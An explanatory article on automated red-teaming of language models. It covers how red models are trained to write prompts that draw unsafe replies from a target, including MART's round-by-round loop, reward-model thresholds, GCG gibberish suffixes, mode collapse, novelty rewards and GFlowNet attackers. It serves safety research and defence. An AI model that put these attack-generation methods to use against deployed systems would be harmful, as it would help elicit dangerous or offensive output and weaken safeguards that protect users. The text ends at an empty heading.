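# Automated red-teaming loops: a red model that attacks, a target that is retrained, and a seed database that is updated

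## What the loop is and where it came from

An automated red-teaming loop uses one language model to attack another in order to find unsafe behaviour and, usually, train it away. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for behaviour its developers do not want, ideally before outsiders find it. A chatbot might produce an insult, a usable answer to a dangerous question or somebody's private phone number. A software agent that reads email and runs commands might obey an instruction that a stranger planted in a message. People first did red-teaming by hand, and many still do. In the loop, models do most of the work. One model writes attacks, another answers them, and a scoring program decides which answers were unsafe. The results are then used in training before the next round.

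### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a piece of text. It starts from a text called the prompt and produces a reply by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Most systems draw each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and an attack that fails once may work on the tenth try.

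After its first training on a very large body of text, a model does little more than continue the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first training, named George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of web page about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

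That further training takes two main forms, and red-teaming loops use both. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the replies they want, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those replies more probable, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own reply, so a good one doesn't have to be supplied. A scorer gives the whole reply a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

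People cannot score every reply in a long training run, so developers often train a reward model to do it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare two replies to the same prompt and another language model learns to give scores that agree with their choices. The score is a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert warns that a model trained hard against a stand-in is prone to over-optimisation, meaning that its score keeps rising after its replies have stopped improving. In a red-teaming loop, this can happen to both the attacking model and its target, since both may be training against such a score.

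### Build it, break it, fix it

Researchers ran this loop with human attackers before it was automated. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) adapted a routine from secure programming exercises to the detection of offensive language. The target was a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive, not a chatbot. The researchers first trained it on a public collection of Wikipedia comments (build it). They then asked crowdworkers for messages that the workers thought offensive but the classifier would mark as safe (break it), retrained the classifier on these messages (fix it), and had the workers attack it again. They ran three rounds and collected 1,000 successful attacks in each.

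Workers could earn up to five points a session by fooling the classifier, with two tries per point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one, but this rule change explains little of the drop, because the original caught something the newer classifier missed in under 1% of cases. In the third round, 64.9% of the messages workers sent would have got past the original classifier but did not get past the retrained one.

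As a control, Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and trained a second series of classifiers on those. The one with the most training data scored 13.7 on the third-round attacks. The score is F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how many of the messages it flags are actually offensive. The classifier trained on all three rounds of attacks scored 59.9, though the comparison is a little generous to it because its training data included other messages from the third round. But a classifier trained only on the first round of attacks, with a third as many collected messages as the control, still scored 32.1. Messages written to beat a model seem to be more useful as training data than messages that are merely offensive. The workers trying to beat a classifier had dropped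 the swear words and turned to negation, figures of speech and remarks that only make sense with some knowledge of the world.

Over the three rounds, the classifier's F1 on the original Wikipedia test fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The retraining also made it robust only to the kind of attack it had been trained on. When the workers moved from single messages to replies within a conversation, where an otherwise harmless sentence can be cruel, their average score went back up to 2.89.

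A year later, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) applied the exercise to the chatbot itself. Crowdworkers talked to it, tried to trick it into saying something offensive, and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. The researchers then used the conversations to make the system more robust. This process takes a lot of labour. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *MART* that Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2-Chat involved more than 350 people and 14 batches of prompts over several months.

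### One model writes test questions for another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the human attackers with a language model. Their target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, and a hand-written prompt that set the tone of a conversation. The red model was also Gopher, with a different prompt. For a judge, they fine-tuned a much smaller version of Gopher on the crowdworkers' conversations from 2020 to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive. The red model wrote a question, the target answered it, and the judge scored the answer.

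"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" tested four ways of generating questions. The simplest was zero-shot prompting, which gives the red model an instruction but no examples. The researchers gave the model the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and had it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. Only 3.7% of these drew offensive replies, but that still gave the researchers 18,444 failures without anyone having to write the questions by hand.

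The next two methods used those failures. In few-shot prompting, the researchers put five of the earlier questions into the red model's prompt as examples. They drew them at random with probability proportional to exp(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and *T* is 0.1, so in any one draw a question with *r* = 1 was about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely to be picked as one with *r* = 0. The share of offensive replies rose, and the questions stayed about as varied as before. In supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned the red model on the failures. It then drew a similar share of offensive replies, but its questions were less varied.

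The fourth method was reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the judge's score. This kind of training tends to settle on a single question that works, so Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. At the weakest penalty they tested, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, over ten times the zero-shot rate of 3.7%. However, 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The red model kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, a question the chatbot answers badly. This narrowing, called mode collapse, makes the 40% hard to interpret. It reflects how reliably the red model could produce a failure, but gives little indication of how many different failures the chatbot had. Someone who wanted a list of things to repair would probably learn more from the zero-shot run.

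With a stronger penalty, the red model's questions were about as difficult and varied as those of the paid human attackers. Fewer of them were offensive in themselves, at most 19% for any of the red model's methods compared with 36% of the human-written questions. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human-collected conversations. Perez and colleagues took these differences as a reason to use both kinds of attacker, which seems right.

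The same arrangement worked for other harms once the researchers changed the red model's prompt and the judge. To look for phone numbers, they needed only a text-matching pattern rather than a second classifier, and it found numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies. Some belonged to real helplines that the chatbot gave in the wrong context. The researchers also acknowledged that a poor judge raises false alarms, which a person can weed out afterwards, and misses failures, which nobody then sees.

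They did not retrain the target, Gopher, and the repairs they proposed were mostly manual, such as deleting an offensive joke that occurred 546 times in the training text, blocking certain phrases, or rewriting the chatbot's prompt. They left two larger ideas to future work. One was to train the target on the cases it had failed. The other was to train the red model and the target jointly against each other, in the hope that repeatedly finding and fixing failures would make the target much more robust. Much of the later work on loops takes up one of these ideas.

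### The four parts, and what changes between rounds

A full loop has four parts: a seed database, a red model, a target and a judge. The seed database stores prompts and gives the red model a starting point, typically an earlier attack to vary. The red model writes new attacks, and the target replies to them. The judge, which may be a reward model, a classifier, a written rubric or a few lines of code, scores the replies. The round ends with updates to the other three parts. Successful attacks can be added to the seed database, the red model's training data or both, and attacks paired with safe replies become training data for the target. Perez and colleagues drew their examples from a pool of zero-shot questions, which was already a simple seed database.

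Few systems update every part, and what they leave fixed affects what the loop can find. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) keeps both models fixed and changes only the handful of example prompts that the red model sees; its main targets are image generators. MART, by Ge and colleagues, fine-tunes both models in turn. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the target at intervals and restarts the red model from scratch each time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, trains attacker and defenders at the same time, mainly on prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material that a model reads.

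| System | Red model | Target | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Trains throughout | Does not change | The same short prompt every time |
| Mehrabi and colleagues, FLIRT | Weights do not change | Does not change | Successful attacks replace earlier examples |
| Ge and colleagues, MART | Fine-tuning each round | Fine-tuning each round | Successful attacks from the round before |
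| Yun and colleagues, Active Attacks | Trains, then returns to its starting weights after each target update | Fine-tuning at intervals | None; stored attacks serve to train the target |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red | Reinforcement learning at each iteration | Reinforcement learning at each iteration | No seed prompts; each iteration draws a task and an attack goal |

In the first two rows, the red model, or its set of examples, adapts to a target whose weights never change. Such a loop can keep finding failures for as long as it runs, but it doesn't make the target any safer.

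### Attack success rate and violation rate

Researchers mainly report a loop's outcome in two similar-looking numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term the same way. The violation rate is the share of the target's replies to a given set of prompts that the judge finds unsafe. Ge and colleagues, for example, count a reply as a violation when their safety reward model scores it below 0.5.

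The attack success rate inside a loop and the violation rate on a fixed set of prompts are calculated in nearly the same way, often with the same judge, but the prompts come from different places. If the prompts stay the same from round to round, a falling violation rate reflects a change in the target. The attack success rate also depends on the red model, which is changing too. It can rise while the target improves, if the red model improves faster, and it can fall because the red model has got stuck. Between the first and second rounds of MART, violations on a fixed set of human-written prompts fell from 15.4% to 10.1%, while the success rate of the red model's new attacks rose from 29.7% to 31.9%. Ge and colleagues call both measures the "violation rate".

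Attack success rates also differ in what they count. In their test of how repeated queries help an attacker, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success if at least one attack on it works. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The success rate per attempt is then 5%, but the rate per test case with twenty attempts allowed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, for the same target and attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year rate under another. They add that the judge is an imperfect substitute for the definition of harm that the researchers care about. This problem affects both rates, because if the judge misses a kind of harm, a target can keep producing it while its score improves.

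## One complete round, step by step

Ge and colleagues published MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming) in November 2023. It updates the red model, the target and the seed database in every round, and its rules are short enough to work through by hand. It is an early design and no longer the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues group it with older systems that only prompted their attackers or trained them on narrow goals. MART trains both models by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, mostly on examples that the loop produces.

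### What the loop starts with

The red model and the target start as the same model. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta language model with 65 billion weights, on 2,852 examples from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, and 1,000 from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen questions and answers. They first removed the Open Assistant examples with labels such as "hate speech" or "violence", so the model learned to follow instructions but learned very little about handling attacks. They call the result Vanilla and use it as their baseline, which is easy to improve on because it had no specific safety training.

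The seed database began as about 2,400 hand-written prompts meant to draw unsafe replies. Each has two labels, which follow the scheme in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models. The violation category is the type of possible harm, such as theft, self-harm or unqualified medical advice. The attack style is how the request is worded, for example with a false premise, deliberate misspellings or a role to play. About 1,700 went into training, and the rest became a test set called SafeEval, which includes every combination of category and style.

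The seeds came without replies, and nobody had to write any because the target generates its own. Two reward models from the Llama 2 project judge each reply, one scoring its safety and the other its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1.

Before the first round, Ge and colleagues drew random pairs of seeds with the same category and style, and trained the red model to write one when shown the other. The target plays no part at this stage, so the red model learns to produce another attack of the same kind but gets no information about which attacks work.

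### Writing new attacks from old ones

A round begins with the attacks that succeeded in the previous round or, in round 1, with the seeds. For each one, the red model receives a short prompt containing the violation category, the old attack and an instruction to write a similar question.

The new question can differ a lot from the old one. Given a slangy question about rolling a joint, the red model asked where to buy cannabis for back pain. Given a request about a corrupt business deal, it asked a politician why their tax cuts had done so much for the rich, which is hardly an attack. Weak attacks like this do little harm, because the red model trains on them only if they draw an unsafe reply, and a good answer to one can still be a useful example for the target.

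The target then writes one reply to each new prompt, at a temperature of 0.7. (The temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens.)

### Sorting the replies

The reward models score every reply for safety and helpfulness. If the safety score is below one threshold, the prompt counts as a successful attack and joins the red model's training data. If the safety score is above a second, higher threshold and the helpfulness score is above a third, the prompt and reply join the target's training data. Everything else is discarded.

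Ge and colleagues got their best results when they set the target's thresholds at 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. The example below uses 0.5, their cut-off for a violation, as the lower threshold. In it, three of the red model's prompts ask, in different words, for help evading tax.

| Imagined reply | Safety | Helpfulness | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to hide cash income | 0.10 | 0.70 | Sends the prompt to the red model's training data |
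| Refuses in one sentence | 0.95 | 0.20 | Drops the prompt and the reply |
| Explains that evasion is illegal, then lists lawful deductions | 0.92 | 0.75 | Sends the prompt and the reply to the target's training data |

The one-sentence refusal has the highest safety score, but the rule excludes it because a target trained on bare refusals would probably refuse too much. In a real example from MART, the target was asked for a tweet claiming that everyone in San Francisco takes hard drugs. It called the claim a harmful stereotype and declined. The reward models gave the reply 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out of the training data. The rule also excludes borderline replies. A safety score of 0.65 doesn't count as a violation, but it is too low for a training example.

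Stricter thresholds leave fewer but better examples. Ge and colleagues varied the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 and the helpfulness threshold from 0 to 0.6, and found that more data did not always give a better model. Results differed little across these ranges, so the method doesn't seem to depend much on the exact thresholds.

With one reply per prompt, this rule keeps the target from training on the attacks that beat it. In the imagined example, the prompt that drew advice on hiding income goes only to the red model, while the target trains on the prompt it answered well. The target will get better at the prompt it failed only if training on similar prompts carries over to it.

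### Updating the two models

The red model trains on each successful attack, paired with the older attack it was imitating when it wrote the new one. The older attack is the input, and the new one is the output the model learns to make more probable. For example, suppose attack A succeeded in round 1, and the red model turned it into B, C and D in round 2. If only C succeeded, the red model trains on the pair (A, C) and not on B or D.

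Attack A worked on the target in round 1 and attack C worked after the target was updated, so the pair shows a change that kept an attack working. From many such pairs, the red model should learn what kinds of changes work on the newer target. The pairs from round 1 are less informative because their inputs are hand-written seeds that may never have worked on this target.

C also joins the seed database, ready for the red model to imitate in round 3. (In one passage, Ge and colleagues have the red model start from all of the previous round's prompts, but their algorithm uses only the successful ones.)

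The target's update is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on its own selected replies. Each round of training starts from both models' current weights. The red model's training data also includes some of the original instruction-following examples, so that it keeps its general ability to converse.

### Extra replies in the first and last rounds

In round 1, too few of the target's replies passed both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds would have let in poor examples, so Ge and colleagues used context distillation, a method from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). This method fine-tunes a model to behave as if a fixed piece of text came before every prompt, so the text itself no longer takes up space and computing time.

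In MART, the fixed text was a safety instruction warning the target that people might ask for criminal or fraudulent content, and telling it to point out the dangers and give a safe answer. The target answered the red model's prompts with this instruction in place, and the reward models scored these replies along with the ordinary ones. The target then trained on the replies that passed, with the instruction removed. This partly makes up for the gap in the sorting rule, because a prompt that has just drawn an unsafe reply from the target can gain a safe one and enter the target's training data.

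Ge and colleagues stopped using context distillation after round 1, when it no longer helped much and could make the target over-cautious. The Llama 2 team had run into the same problem. A safety instruction greatly improved replies that had scored badly, but it could make good replies vague and less relevant to the question, so the team kept the new reply only when it scored higher than the original.

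The shortage of training examples returned in the last round, this time because the target's replies to the red model's prompts had largely stopped changing. Ge and colleagues responded with rejection sampling. They had the target generate several replies to each prompt at different temperatures, then picked one passing reply at random, if there was one. Suppose each reply independently has a 30% chance of passing. With one reply each, 1,000 prompts would yield about 300 training examples. With five replies each, about 832 prompts would have at least one passing reply (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.832).

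Both methods make more use of the prompts that the red model has already produced. This helps the target but gives the red model no new attacks to build on.

### A thousand prompts in round 1 and round 4

Suppose that the red model writes 1,000 prompts in each round. In round 1, 29.74% of its prompts drew a violation, which would be about 297 successful attacks. These attacks give the red model 297 training pairs and are also the starting points for round 2. Of the 703 replies that are not violations, only some pass the target's stricter thresholds. If 400 did, the target would have 400 examples to train on, plus any that context distillation added. The remaining 303 replies would go unused.

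By round 4 the success rate was 10.21%, or about 102 prompts in 1,000. That left up to 898 acceptable replies for training the target, but only about a third as many training pairs for the red model as in round 1. To write 1,000 prompts for a fifth round, the red model would need almost ten variants of each of those 102 prompts, compared with three or four when there were 297. The variants would probably be more alike, and the target would already have trained on many similar prompts.

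### Violation rates over the four rounds

Ge and colleagues tested the target on the same two sets of prompts throughout. SafeEval comes from the same hand-written collection as the seeds. Anthropic Harmless is a public set of adversarial prompts from Anthropic, so it better tests whether the training carries over to prompts from elsewhere. The table also includes the success rate of the red model's new prompts, which were different in every round.

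| Share of replies judged unsafe | Vanilla | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval (752 prompts) | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic Harmless (2,312 prompts) | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| Red model's new prompts | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

On SafeEval, the number of violations fell from 236 to 36, a reduction of 84.7%. Round 1 removed 120 violations, more than half of the total reduction. Round 4 removed eight on SafeEval and nine out of 169 on Anthropic Harmless, changes small enough that they could be due to chance.

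Violations on Anthropic Harmless fell by 74% over the four rounds, so most of the improvement carried over. But the target began with more violations on SafeEval than on Anthropic Harmless and ended with fewer, which suggests that training helped most with the kinds of attack in the original seeds.

These rates come from the same safety reward model that chose the training data. Human raters also found an improvement, but a smaller one, from 17.2% to 8.0% on SafeEval. As scored by the reward model, MART's final rate of 4.79% was above the 2.1% of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had gone through Meta's much larger human red-teaming effort. That seems a good result for a loop that began with about 1,700 training prompts, although Vanilla's lack of safety training left many easy improvements to make.

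The gains were smaller when other researchers ran the method on different models. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used three rounds of MART as a baseline in *MTSA*, whose own loop trains on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They applied MART to Zephyr-7B-Beta and Llama 2-7B-Chat, chat models with about a tenth as many weights as LLaMA 65B. On BeaverTails, a safety test of single prompts, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 24.5% to 15.5% for Zephyr and from 21.5% to about 15% for Llama 2. Against the paper's strongest multi-turn attacker, the attack success rate fell from 74.5% to 48.5% for Zephyr and from 50.5% to 36.5% for Llama 2.

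Guo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they tested MART against multi-turn attacks, which were a hard test because MART trains only on single prompts. Their results still followed the same pattern as the original ones. Against the multi-turn attacker, at least half of each model's improvement came in the first round, and the third round added little. Both models also lost some general ability, whereas Ge and colleagues had found only a small drop in helpfulness.

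### The rise in round 2 and the stop at round 4

Ge and colleagues say the violation rate fell from round to round on every dataset, but on the red model's own prompts it rose slightly in round 2. If each figure came from 1,000 prompts, a rise of two percentage points could easily be chance. But we still need to explain why the rate didn't fall, when violations on SafeEval fell by a third over the same period.

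The likely reason is that the red model improved about as much as the target did. In round 1, it had only been trained to imitate hand-written prompts, and its seeds might or might not work. In round 2, it had trained on attacks that had beaten this target, and all its seeds were such attacks. Both changes would raise its success rate.

It is harder to tell how effective the red model was at the start, because Ge and colleagues do not specify whether they tested its prompts on the target before or after each round's fine-tuning. If the 29.74% violation rate in round 1 was measured before fine-tuning, the red model's first prompts were about as effective as the hand-written ones in SafeEval, which drew violations 31.38% of the time. If it was measured afterwards, they were almost twice as effective, since SafeEval's rate was then 15.43%.

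After round 2, the target improved faster than the red model, whose success rate fell to 20.33% and then to 10.21%. Ge and colleagues then stopped because there were too few successful attacks to train on in another round. Successful attacks also become rarer for human attackers. *Llama 2* reports that over several rounds of red-teaming and retraining for the 7B model, the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

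The loop therefore ended when this red model ran short of attacks, while the target still had weaknesses. The target still gave violating responses to 36 of the 752 hand-written prompts in SafeEval and 160 of the 2,312 in Anthropic Harmless. Ge and colleagues thought further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, either from people or other automated methods.

### Comparing other red models

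Ge and colleagues also ran the loop with other ways of generating attacks. The simplest was the few-shot prompting that Perez and colleagues had used, with Vanilla as the red model and no updates to its weights. It had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, which gave the target little to learn from, and it improved the target's safety the least.

MART also reports a test in which the trained red model saw three old attacks at a time instead of one. The new attacks were less successful and less varied. Grouping the old attacks also leaves fewer prompts for the red model. If each old attack appears in only one prompt, 300 of them in groups of three make 100 prompts instead of 300.

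The other alternative was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The attacker adds this string, usually gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. Ge and colleagues tested two versions, one optimised against a single model and one optimised on four smaller models and transferred to the target. Both drew more harmful replies than any other method in round 1, but they lost much of their effect once the target had trained on them. The strings always came at the end of the prompt, so they were probably easy to recognise. Training on them also did little to improve the target's safety on SafeEval, whose prompts are in ordinary language. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, GCG was designed for models that don't change, and it might do better if adapted to a target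 that does.

MART's comparison with few-shot prompting is its closest test of whether training the red model is worthwhile, but it doesn't separate the effects of two kinds of training. The prompted red model was Vanilla, which had neither the initial training on pairs of seeds nor the updates after each round, so MART's advantage could come from either. Including a red model that was trained on the seed pairs and then kept fixed would have shown how much the updates add.

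## How the red model is trained

MART's red model learns by imitating attacks that worked. Many later red models use reinforcement learning instead, with the judge's score as the reward. Perez and colleagues found that this can produce a very effective red model that keeps producing similar attacks. Much of the research since then has tried to make the attacks more varied while keeping them effective.

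### The standard objective

The usual aim is to find the red model that maximises

average score − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *π* is the red model, and *π*(*x*) is the probability that it writes the prompt *x*. The score is typically the judge's estimate of the probability that a reply is harmful. The average covers both the red model's prompts and the target's replies, since both vary from one attempt to the next.

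The reference model, *π*₀, is usually a copy of the red model from before this training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the red model has moved away from it. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of *π*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*) over the prompts *x* that the red model writes. If the red model is 148 times as likely as the reference model to write a prompt, the logarithm for that prompt is about 5. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and *β* sets how heavily the objective penalises it.

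Without this penalty, the red model may write gibberish that happens to score highly. Few real users would write such prompts, and Lee, Kim and colleagues point out in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) that a simple filter for improbable text can block them. The reference model almost never writes gibberish, so the penalty for it is large.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines natural attacks more strictly, as text that the target itself might plausibly write. It adds a reward based on the probability that the target assigns to the attack, averaged over its tokens. Starting from harmless Reddit conversations, the red model writes two continuations, the target continues each of them, and training favours the one with the higher combined reward for toxicity and probability. The resulting attacks drew toxic text at 2 to 23 times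 the baseline rate, and the targets assigned them higher probabilities than human-written or other automated attacks. However, the targets had no safety tuning, and the method requires their token probabilities during training, which an outside tester may not have.

### The best possible red model

The standard objective has an exact solution. Write *s*(*x*) for the average score of the prompt *x* over the target's replies. The objective is then the average, over the red model's prompts, of

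*s*(*x*) − *β* log(*π*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*))

Yun and colleagues give the red model that maximises this:

*π*\*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) exp(*s*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of *π*₀(*x*) exp(*s*(*x*)/*β*) over all possible prompts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best red model, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get *s*(*x*) = *β* log(*π*\*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*)) + *β* log *Z*. When we substitute this into the objective, the *π*₀ terms cancel and leave

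*β* log *Z* − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*)

The first term is the same for every red model. The second is zero when *π* equals *π*\* and negative otherwise, so no other red model can do better than *π*\*.

The ideal red model therefore starts from the reference model's probability for each prompt and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. (Perez and colleagues used the same factor to draw their few-shot examples, with *T* in place of *β*.) Suppose the reference model writes two prompts equally often, and they score 0.9 and 0.8. With *β* = 1, the ideal red model writes the higher-scoring one 1.1 times as often as the other. The ratio rises to 2.7 with *β* = 0.1 and to about 22,000 with *β* = 0.01.

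Prompts with equal scores keep the proportions they had in the reference model, so the objective doesn't favor repetition as long as *β* is large enough. But against a well-defended target, a red model trained with a large *β* hardly ever succeeds. Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's prompts scores 1 and the rest score 0. With *β* = 0.1, only about 2% of the ideal red model's prompts would succeed. Lowering *β* to 0.05 raises this to 99.8%, but a prompt scoring 0.9 then becomes 7.4 times as likely as an equally natural one scoring 0.8.

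### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is named after the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. For a red model, a mode is a family of similar prompts that it writes often. A collapsed red model writes prompts from only a few families that score well and misses others that would also work.

In one extreme case, Lee and colleagues trained a red model against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model. They used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with the standard objective. Over 98% of the red model's prompts drew a harmful reply, but the prompts were almost identical. When tested on ten other models, the same prompts worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine.

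A small *β* is one cause of collapse. If *β* is zero, the red model can reach the maximum average score by writing only its best prompt. But a red model can collapse even when the ideal model would write varied prompts, because it learns only from the prompts it writes. Once it finds one that works, training makes that prompt more likely, so the red model writes it more often, training reinforces it again, and the model rarely tries alternatives. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) points out that neither the score nor the KL penalty rewards the red model for trying something new.

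Hong and colleagues tested two simple ways to make the attacks more varied. Raising *β* increased variety but made the attacks less effective, because it kept the red model close to a reference model that was poor at attacking. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to as high as 2.0 added some variety, but far less than their own method did.

### Rewarding new attacks

Curiosity-driven red-teaming adds three terms to the standard objective. The first is an entropy bonus, which rewards the red model for keeping its choice of words random. The other two are novelty rewards, which compare each new prompt with all the prompts the red model has already written in training.

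One novelty reward compares wording, using the negative of Self-BLEU, a score that rises with the number of short word sequences a prompt shares with the others. The other compares meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This second reward is minus the sum of the new prompt's similarities to the earlier ones. Because earlier prompts stay in the comparison, the red model gets a smaller reward each time it repeats an attack.

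Hong and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million weights, as the red model. In the first test, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another copy of GPT-2 continued the text. The novelty rewards made the attacks much more varied without reducing the share that led to toxic text. On two models trained to follow instructions, the attacks were both more varied and more effective. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks were harder to find on these models, which gave an advantage to a red model that explored more. The entropy bonus did little by itself, but combining all three terms produced the most varied attacks.

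Some of the gain in diversity was almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured it with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, which they had also rewarded. Their most striking claim was that this tiny red model found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2-7B-Chat, which had extensive safety training, but the examples they print are unconvincing. In one, the target tells the user that the user is a language model and so can't become a doctor, and the judge puts the probability of toxicity at 94%. In another, the target denies that college football is a real activity. These replies are strange but not toxic, so the true number of successes is probably well below 196.

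Lee and colleagues later tried novelty rewards on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2b-it, with a judge better suited to safety-trained targets, and the red model found no successful attacks. They were comparing novelty rewards with their own method and may not have found the best settings for them. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that the weights on the novelty rewards need tuning, or novelty can dominate the objective.

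### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues replaced reward maximisation with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If two very different attacks have the same reward, the red model should write them equally often. The reward for a prompt is

*R*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)^(1/*β*) × *π*₀(*x*)^(1/*γ*)

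where *g*(*x*) is the geometric mean of the judge's scores for several replies to the prompt. The constants *β* and *γ* set how much weight goes to the score and how much to the reference model. In the experiments *β* was 0.1 and *γ* was 1, so the reward was the tenth power of the score times the reference probability.

This resembles the ideal red model for the standard objective, but it gives harmless prompts much less weight. In the standard solution, a score of 0 gives a factor of exp(0) = 1, so harmless prompts can outweigh the successful ones because there are so many of them. With the tenth power, a prompt that scores 0.01 gets a factor of 10⁻²⁰, so it has almost no weight.

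The training minimises a quantity called the trajectory-balance loss:

(log *Z* + log *π*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

Here *Z* is a single number that the training adjusts along with the red model. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then *π*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, so the red model writes each prompt with probability proportional to its reward.

Suppose only two attacks work, each with a reward of 1, and *Z* is 2. The red model should then write each attack 50% of the time. If it writes attack A 90% of the time and attack B 10% of the time, the expression inside the brackets is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. Training therefore makes A less likely, even though A works, and makes B more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't limit how often the red model should use a successful attack in this way.

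The loss also applies to any prompt, regardless of who wrote it or when. About half of the training prompts came from a store of earlier ones, and the red model wrote the rest during training, at varying temperatures. An attack that the red model has stopped writing can therefore still affect its training.

*β* and *γ* were hard to balance. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that all scored close to the maximum. The reference model's log-probabilities for them were about −83, −88 and −26, so the third prompt's reward was more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the others. A red model that followed these rewards exactly would almost never write the first two.

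So the researchers added a second stage. They collected the first-stage prompts whose score passed a threshold and whose reference probability passed a lenient one. They then fine-tuned the red model from its starting weights on these prompts, counting each prompt equally. This is close to the supervised learning in Perez and colleagues' study, but with a more varied set of attacks. Against Llama 2-7B-Chat, the second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

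The table shows how often attacks trained on Gemma-2b-it worked on that model and on three others.

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama 2-7B-Chat | Llama 3-70B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

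Most of the success rate depends on the second stage, after which the red model no longer samples in proportion to reward. The GFlowNet therefore seems more useful for finding attacks than as the finished red model. It is still essential because the second stage learns from the prompts it collects. Against Llama 2-7B-Chat, the first stage collected 9,021 high-scoring prompts, while training with novelty rewards collected none.

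The stored prompts also make it possible to attack a new target with little extra training. Lee and colleagues ran them on the new model, kept the ones that worked and repeated only the second stage. The resulting attacks succeeded much more often than the original red model's.

Later work has tried to make the first stage more stable. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) removes *Z* from the training, since estimating it is one source of instability. The method compares prompts in pairs. Because *Z* is the same for every prompt, subtracting one prompt's log *π*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*) from another's cancels it. The method also masks unreliable rewards and adds a term that discourages gibberish. The paper reports more stable training with the same ideal red model, and attacks that are effective and diverse.

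### Choosing the goal before the attack

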